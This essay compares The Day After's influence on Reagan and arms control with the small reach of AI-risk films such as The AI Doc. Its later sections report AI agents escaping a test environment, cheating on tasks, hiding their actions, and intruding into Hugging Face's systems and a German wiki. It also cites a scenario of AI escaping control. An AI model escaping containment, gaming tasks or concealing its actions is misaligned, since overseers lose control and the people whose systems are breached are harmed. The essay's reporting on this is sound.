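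The Reagan administration's strategy for responding to the film seems to have worked. In *A chance for a propaganda coup?*, Adrian Hänni (2016) found that the administration took unusual care not to attack the film or its producers in public, and worked with private conservative groups to promote its own policies. Hänni concludes that it shifted the debate from the horror of nuclear war to ways of preventing it, where advocates of a strong defence had more to say. The polls that found a rise in support for Reagan after the broadcast fit this account.

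This evidence shows that the people around Reagan treated the film as a reason to explain their policy better, but it doesn't show what Reagan felt. Hopkins found the film terrifying and expected millions of viewers to feel the same, yet he proposed no change to the policy.

### The memoir and the telegram

According to Overpeck's summary of the passage, Reagan's memoir links the film to SDI, although a popular claim is that it links the film directly to the INF Treaty. Reagan repeated what he had written in his diary and said the film had shown him that nobody could win a nuclear war. When he realised that some officers on both sides thought otherwise, he ordered faster research on missile defence, which he considered the best hope of preventing a war.

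If that recollection is accurate, it weakens the popular claim more than it supports it. SDI was a major obstacle to an arms deal at Reykjavik, and the INF Treaty became possible only after Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI. So the one policy change that Reagan reportedly linked to the film concerned a programme that helped to delay the treaty. The recollection is also doubtful evidence of what he learned in 1983, because he had been saying since the spring of 1982 that a nuclear war was unwinnable.

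In a 2010 interview, Meyer called it a myth that Reagan sent him a telegram after a summit with Gorbachev saying "Don't think your movie didn't have any part of this, because it did." He said the sentiment came from a letter that a friend had written to him. A government adviser who was also a friend of Meyer's told him that the Joint Chiefs of Staff sat through a screening as if "turned to stone". That may well be true, but it is not evidence of what they did afterward.

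### What else explains the treaty

Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the film. In August 1945, less than three weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, he became an officer of the Hollywood chapter of a liberal veterans' group that wanted to hand American nuclear power to the United Nations. Paul Lettow describes this in a book on Reagan's quest for abolition, excerpted by Powell's. During his last seven years in office, Reagan spoke of the need to eliminate nuclear weapons on more than 150 occasions, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution.

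In *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, Ronald Granieri argues that historians who see a reversal in late 1983 mistake a change in Reagan's tone for a change in his aims. On this view, Reagan built up American forces so that he could negotiate reductions from a position of strength, and he was sincere about both the buildup and the reductions. Many of his advisers did not believe him. Shultz told his staff to get used to Reagan's ideas when some in the arms control world thought they were "nuts". Granieri adds that Fischer has since substantially revised the reversal thesis.

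Reagan's later conduct suggests that he meant the 1981 offer, known as the zero option, since he took up abolition again at Reykjavik and signed when Gorbachev accepted his terms. Officials evidently wanted the offer for different reasons, however. Thomas Graham, an official in the arms control agency, said the administration chose it to make sure that the talks failed and the deployment went ahead. If so, a defender of the film could argue that Reagan still had to change his mind before he could sign. But Richard Perle, who devised the offer, said Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was initially reluctant to make it because he feared that the Soviets might accept.

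Supporters of the arms build-up think it forced the Soviet Union to give way. George Bush said in 1992 that "peace through strength" had worked and that the administration had not listened to the freeze campaigners. The deployment gave the United States missiles to trade away. But Gorbachev and two of his senior officials denied that American military power had intimidated them, and the build-up alone cannot explain why an American president would want to trade the missiles.

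Wittner credits the peace movement and has considerable evidence that officials listened to it. McFarlane ran a White House group to counter the freeze campaign and ordered officials from every relevant agency to make at least four public appearances in thirty days. Congress would not pay for new missiles unless Reagan also pursued arms control, and in the end it funded only fifty of the two hundred MX missiles he wanted. On the night of the zero option speech, a State Department official joked to a leading European campaigner that the idea had come from the protesters' banners.

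Wittner gives another explanation for the January 1984 speech. Compromise in the missile talks had failed, and huge demonstrations in Western Europe had rattled Reagan and Shultz. Reagan's campaign strategists regarded the public's fear of nuclear war as "a huge vulnerability" in the coming election. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist who drafted the speech, had joined the White House staff some months earlier, after officials told him the president had decided it was time to negotiate. Reagan may well have made that decision before he saw the film.

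The film could still have mattered indirectly, by strengthening a movement the administration was already responding to. But Wittner does not mention the film, and researchers who studied its audience found little of the extra public pressure this would have required. The movement had built most of its strength in 1981 and 1982, before the broadcast.

Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, was the first Soviet leader willing to accept Reagan's terms. In February 1987 he told the Politburo that a separate missile deal would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". Soviet television first showed *The Day After* that May, too late for the broadcast to influence his offer.

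These explanations are compatible. Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons made him willing to accept zero, while protest and Congress made it politically difficult for his administration to abandon arms control. The new missiles gave him something to offer, and Gorbachev accepted. Granieri thinks neither Reagan's long-held views nor the politics of 1986 and 1987 would have been enough alone. Each of these causes explains a step the treaty needed, but it is hard to name a step that would have failed if Reagan had never seen the film.

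The strongest remaining case for the film's influence is that it may have contributed slightly to Reagan's softer tone in January 1984. He already feared nuclear war and had other reasons to be afraid that autumn, but the film distressed him, and he still remembered it when he wrote his memoir. Some influence is therefore plausible, though nobody can measure it against that of Able Archer, the protests or the coming election. Reagan saw the film at Camp David in October, so even this effect would not have depended on the 100 million people who watched it in November.

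## Whether an AI catastrophe can be shown in the same way

A film-maker could show one AI disaster as vividly as *The Day After* showed a nuclear attack. It would be harder to persuade viewers that this was the disaster to fear, or to get half the country to watch. The main attempt so far, the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, does not depict a catastrophe and has reached a small fraction of the 1983 audience. In 2026 politicians responded more openly to real AI incidents than to any film.

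### *The AI Doc*

Harris and Raskin contacted Kwan and another producer, Jonathan Wang, soon after ChatGPT came out. Kwan and Wang had recently made *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, a comic fantasy that later won the Oscar for best picture. Kwan told the Center for Humane Technology that they did not know at first whether to make a documentary or a drama. They wanted a film that anyone's parents or neighbours could follow. They hoped to finish in nine months but took two and a half years.

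They built the film around its directors, Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, who were both expecting their first children. Kwan saw a parallel with humanity bringing something new into the world without knowing how it would turn out. The choice also gave the film a story to hold it together, which it needed because no single disaster summed up AI.

Roher appears as a worried father-to-be. He asks experts how AI works and what could go wrong, including human extinction, then tells his pregnant wife what he heard. She sends him out again to find some hope. He meets people who are excited about the technology, but he cannot reconcile what they say with the earlier warnings. So he interviews the chief executives of three of the five leading AI companies, none of whom reassures him. The last part of the film lists ways for viewers to get involved.

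*The Day After* showed viewers one outcome, while *The AI Doc* shows a man listening to people who disagree about the outcome. Wang described the film's path as "this is bad", then "it's good", then "it's both". This approach may be fairer to the subject, but it makes viewers less likely to come away with the single shared feeling that Raskin wanted. When the film opened at Sundance on 27 January 2026, the audience heard Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, say that he was not scared and was expecting a child in March. Silverstein (2026), in *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, describes the audience's response as half laugh and half gasp.

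Many critics liked the balance of *The AI Doc*. The critical consensus on Rotten Tomatoes is that the film is a "balanced inquiry" with a touching amount of humanity. On RogerEbert.com, *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* praised it for trying to start a conversation rather than settle one. But Ty Burr gave it two and a half stars out of four and thought it did not go nearly far enough.

The harshest review came from The Verge, a technology news site. In *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists*, Pulliam-Moore (2026) found "too much access and not enough thought". Pulliam-Moore thinks AI's promoters and detractors both talk about it in "feverish hyperbole". On that view, a film that gives each side a generous hearing just repeats the exaggerations of both.

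Few people saw *The AI Doc* in cinemas. According to The Numbers, it opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March and took $646,020 that weekend, or $822 per cinema. At about $12 a ticket, that is fewer than 70 people per cinema over three days. Takings fell 61% the next weekend, and by 9 April the total was $1,271,825, or roughly 106,000 tickets. About a thousand people watched *The Day After* for every ticket sold to *The AI Doc*. The small crowds also mattered because Kwan had urged people to see the film in cinemas so that they would realise they were not alone. One journalist who watched it by himself told Kwan he wished he had had someone to talk to afterwards.

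The film later went to the streaming service Peacock, and on 15 September to Netflix. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it, which is a count of potential viewers. In its first two weeks on Netflix, the film did not enter the weekly top ten for English-language films. Tenth place took 2.2 million views in the first week, according to Netflix (2026), and 2.5 million in the second, according to the next Netflix chart, so the film had fewer than 4.7 million views worldwide in that time. Even if each view represented two people, fewer than ten million people watched it on Netflix in those two weeks, whereas *The Day After* reached 100 million Americans in one evening. The comparison is a little unfair because the film is not available in every country, according to Netflix's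 *The AI Doc* page, and the chart leaves out Peacock and rentals.

Evidence of the film's effect on viewers is anecdotal. Raskin saw people at Sundance cry, laugh and gasp, and said that the screening renewed his own commitment. Nobody appears to have questioned viewers before and after they watched it, as several research teams did for *The Day After* in 1983, and no legislator appears to have credited the film with changing their mind. *What Are the Odds?* (Becker, 2026), published in the conservative outlet RedState, describes it as suspicious that Netflix released the film as a "kill switch" bill for AI reached the Senate, but the timing alone does not show that one led to the other.

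*The Day After* frightened people without offering them a remedy, and the campaigners learned from that weakness. The Center for Humane Technology's page for *The AI Doc* gives viewers a discussion guide, a policy plan built on seven principles and a movement to join. But with an audience this small, the material is unlikely to have much effect.

### Too many disasters

Kwan thinks *The Day After* had an easier subject, because nuclear war has one worst case and everyone who saw it could agree that they did not want it. AI affects so many parts of life that "you could make a million movies". Harris borrows the philosopher Timothy Morton's word "hyper-object" for a problem so spread out that nobody sees all of it. One person notices a data centre on old farmland, another has a niece who cannot find work, and a third reads that an AI model has rewritten its own code, but few of them would think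 they had seen the same thing.

Polls show that Americans' fears about AI are scattered. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, yet Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern is his job. He already has a vivid picture of what he fears, an endless train of self-driving trucks on Interstate 35, but it has nothing to do with extinction.

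Film-makers disagree about the worst case too. At the same Sundance festival, Valerie Veatch presented *Ghost in the Machine*, a sceptical documentary whose publicity quotes a critic saying it could "burst the 'AI' bubble". The makers of *The AI Doc* asked every interviewee what they could do to ruin the film. Some warned against a killer-robot story, while others feared the film would ignore the possibility that the whole subject was hype.

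Meyer's film shows a single war, which begins over Berlin and destroys Kansas City. Viewers understood that a real war might begin elsewhere and hit other cities, but any large nuclear war would have caused much the same destruction, so even a viewer who doubted the Berlin plot had reason to fear the ending. An AI drama could also follow one disaster in one town, but its audience would find it harder to generalise, because the possible outcomes of AI differ as much as the events that might lead to them. The remedies differ too, since stricter containment of AI agents would not stop a truck driver from losing his job to AI.

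### Experts who disagree

In 1983 the film-makers could draw on Hiroshima and on official studies of what nuclear weapons do. Sagan and Kissinger argued about policy on live television, but neither doubted that a warhead would destroy Kansas City. AI experts, by contrast, disagree about whether a catastrophe is possible and how it would happen. *The AI Doc* includes people working on AI risk who do not expect their children to reach high school, and people who expect AI to cure diseases. An essay from the Social Science Research Council treats the predictions of doom as another version of old stories about the apocalypse, more interesting as a sign of buried anxieties than as a guide to policy.

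A panel after an AI drama would therefore spend much of its time debating whether the film was nonsense. AI also changes faster than a film crew can work. Nonfics' review of *The AI Doc* agrees with someone in the film who predicts that its examples will look clumsy by the time it comes out. The producers tried to avoid this by concentrating on what would still be true in six years, which pushed them further towards explanation and away from events.

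Still, experts in 1983 disagreed about some aspects of nuclear war. Nobody knew how likely one was, and some officials said that most Americans could survive it. Meyer's film disputed the claim about survival but did not estimate the likelihood of war. A film about AI could likewise show how a disaster might unfold without claiming that it will.

No event has shown everyone the harm AI can do, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. The nearest equivalent is a cyberattack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents' Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026) describes how AI agents created by OpenAI researchers got out of a closed test environment, worked together to cheat on their tasks and tried to hide what they had done. Hundreds of them took about 17,000 actions on Hugging Face's systems in two days. Netflix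 released a documentary about the attack, *AI Gone Wild*, on 12 October.

The film depicts real events, so nobody can dismiss it as speculation. But the attack left no ruined city to film, so the makers had to animate the intrusion. They used AI tools to give the agents voices that express surprise and excitement, based on a report by METR, which evaluates AI models. Viewers may come away with a strong impression of characters plotting, which the agents' written messages only partly justify. The film also shows only an intrusion, so viewers still have to imagine a catastrophe.

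### The benefits of AI

AI might give many people things they want, unlike nuclear war, which no one in 1983 wanted in any amount. The poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans would like to slow AI's development but not stop it, and that they were hopeful about scientific advances and worried about jobs. While making the film, Wang concluded that nobody could filter out AI's harms and keep its benefits.

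Harris argues that the benefits and risks of AI are not symmetrical. A new cancer drug does nothing to prevent an attack with a biological weapon, but such an attack could leave a society unable to use the drug. This is a good reason to deal with the worst risks first, though it would be hard to film because it is an argument rather than an image.

The political dispute in 1983 was about nuclear weapons, whose defenders thought that deterrence had kept the peace, so the contrast with AI is weaker than it looks. People also seem to want controls on AI despite its benefits. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders report, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while only about half said that about promoting innovation.

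AI's benefits give the companies developing it an easy way to answer a frightening film. A company could agree that AI is dangerous, much as Reagan's White House agreed that nuclear war was, and present itself as the careful developer that should build it first.

### Who could act on the fear

The United States and the Soviet Union controlled all the missiles that the INF Treaty later eliminated, and their negotiators were still meeting when *The Day After* aired. If the film had changed Reagan's mind, he could have given the American negotiators new instructions immediately. AI belongs to competing companies in several countries, so no single viewer could change the policy of them all. Missiles are also easier to count than AI models, which their owners can copy.

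In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), an interview broadcast in October, Harris said that the race changes once "the fear of all of us losing" exceeds each competitor's fear of losing to the others. That would require the competitors to share the fear and to know that they share it, but Americans cannot learn what Chinese developers fear from a film that only Americans watch.

Campaigners for an AI slowdown have one advantage over the nuclear freeze campaigners of 1983, who had no missile manufacturers on their side. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026) reported in September that the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown while President Trump wanted acceleration. Ortutay and Sanders explain that Trump feared a slowdown would give China an advantage. Governments can restrain companies, and only a few lead the field.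 The main obstacle is then doubt that the other side would stop too, much as it was for the freeze campaigners.

### A scattered audience

Three networks dominated American television in 1983, so a single broadcast could reach a huge share of the country. By contrast, *60 Minutes*, the CBS news programme, drew 6.8 million viewers on a Sunday in September 2026 (McNulty, 2026, *NETFLIX Hits '26 Film Low Point*). Streaming hits are bigger but less concentrated. The thriller *The Whisper Man* had 33.4 million views, spread over many countries and several days (Seitz, 2026, *'The Whisper Man' Climbs to No. 1 Movie on Netflix*). The Super Bowl still draws more than 100 million Americans, but no film-maker can expect that slot. Meyer said in 2023 that no streaming service wanted a new version of *The Day After*.

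An advocate could point out that the debate over the 1983 broadcast also reached people who didn't watch the film. A controversy can still spread that way today, and faster, even if people watch on different nights.

Worried people can also learn about each other from polls. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast and only 8% think too slowly, and that people in both parties are concerned. Anyone who reads those figures knows roughly what Harris wants a film to reveal. Many people will never see a news story about a poll, and it is a much weaker public event than a broadcast everyone discusses the next morning. But if most Americans already realise that their neighbours are worried, a mass audience would add less than Harris hopes.

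### Reaching a few leaders

A story doesn't need a mass audience if it reaches the right official. Reagan saw *The Day After* privately, and President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, a thriller about a rogue AI, at Camp David in 2023. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Biden signed an executive order on AI that October. Reed's remark suggests that the film may have added to a concern Biden already had, and the evidence about Reagan supports no more than that.

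The other known case involves a written scenario, *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues. It describes step by step how AI could escape human control within a few years. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* in May, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, and interviewed Vice President J. D. Vance the same month. Vance said he had read the scenario. Zvi Mowshowitz called this a pleasant surprise in *AI #117*, an issue of his AI newsletter.

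Reading *AI 2027* did not turn Vance into a pessimist about AI in general. City Journal quotes him telling Douthat that technology disrupts jobs but more often makes workers productive than replaces them. That remark is about employment, so it is weak evidence of what he thought of the scenario's darker chapters. No official appears to have said publicly that *AI 2027*, or any film, changed a decision about AI. The scenario's advantage was that it could give specific dates and mechanisms for an official to check and did not have to entertain anyone.

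Someone reading alone, however, feels none of the public pressure that Harris considers essential. If insiders already accept the danger, as he reports, a better story would not change what they do.

### Real incidents

Politicians did respond openly to the Hugging Face attack. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September about the attack and the wider dangers of AI. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the attack. By then, OpenAI's agents were also known to have hijacked a German wiki for two months, and six research groups said the agents had passed messages through at least ten other sites.

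A week after the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) linked the bill to alarm about rogue agents. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

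The incident's link to politics is much more direct than any found for *The AI Doc*. Sanders named it as a reason for the briefing, and news of the briefing came out before the film reached Netflix. The incident was not the only cause, since jobs and data centres were already issues in the midterm elections. Proposing a bill is also far easier than passing one, and a film may have helped some people to see the attack as a warning rather than an ordinary hack. Even so, senators can ask investigators what the agents did and get an answer, while they can always dismiss fiction by saying it will not happen.

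There is also clearer evidence that the incidents have helped the film than that it has helped anyone respond to them. When Roher and Harris appeared on *Democracy Now!* in October, more than six months after the cinema release, the programme introduced *The AI Doc* by pointing to the AI-driven hacks since its release.
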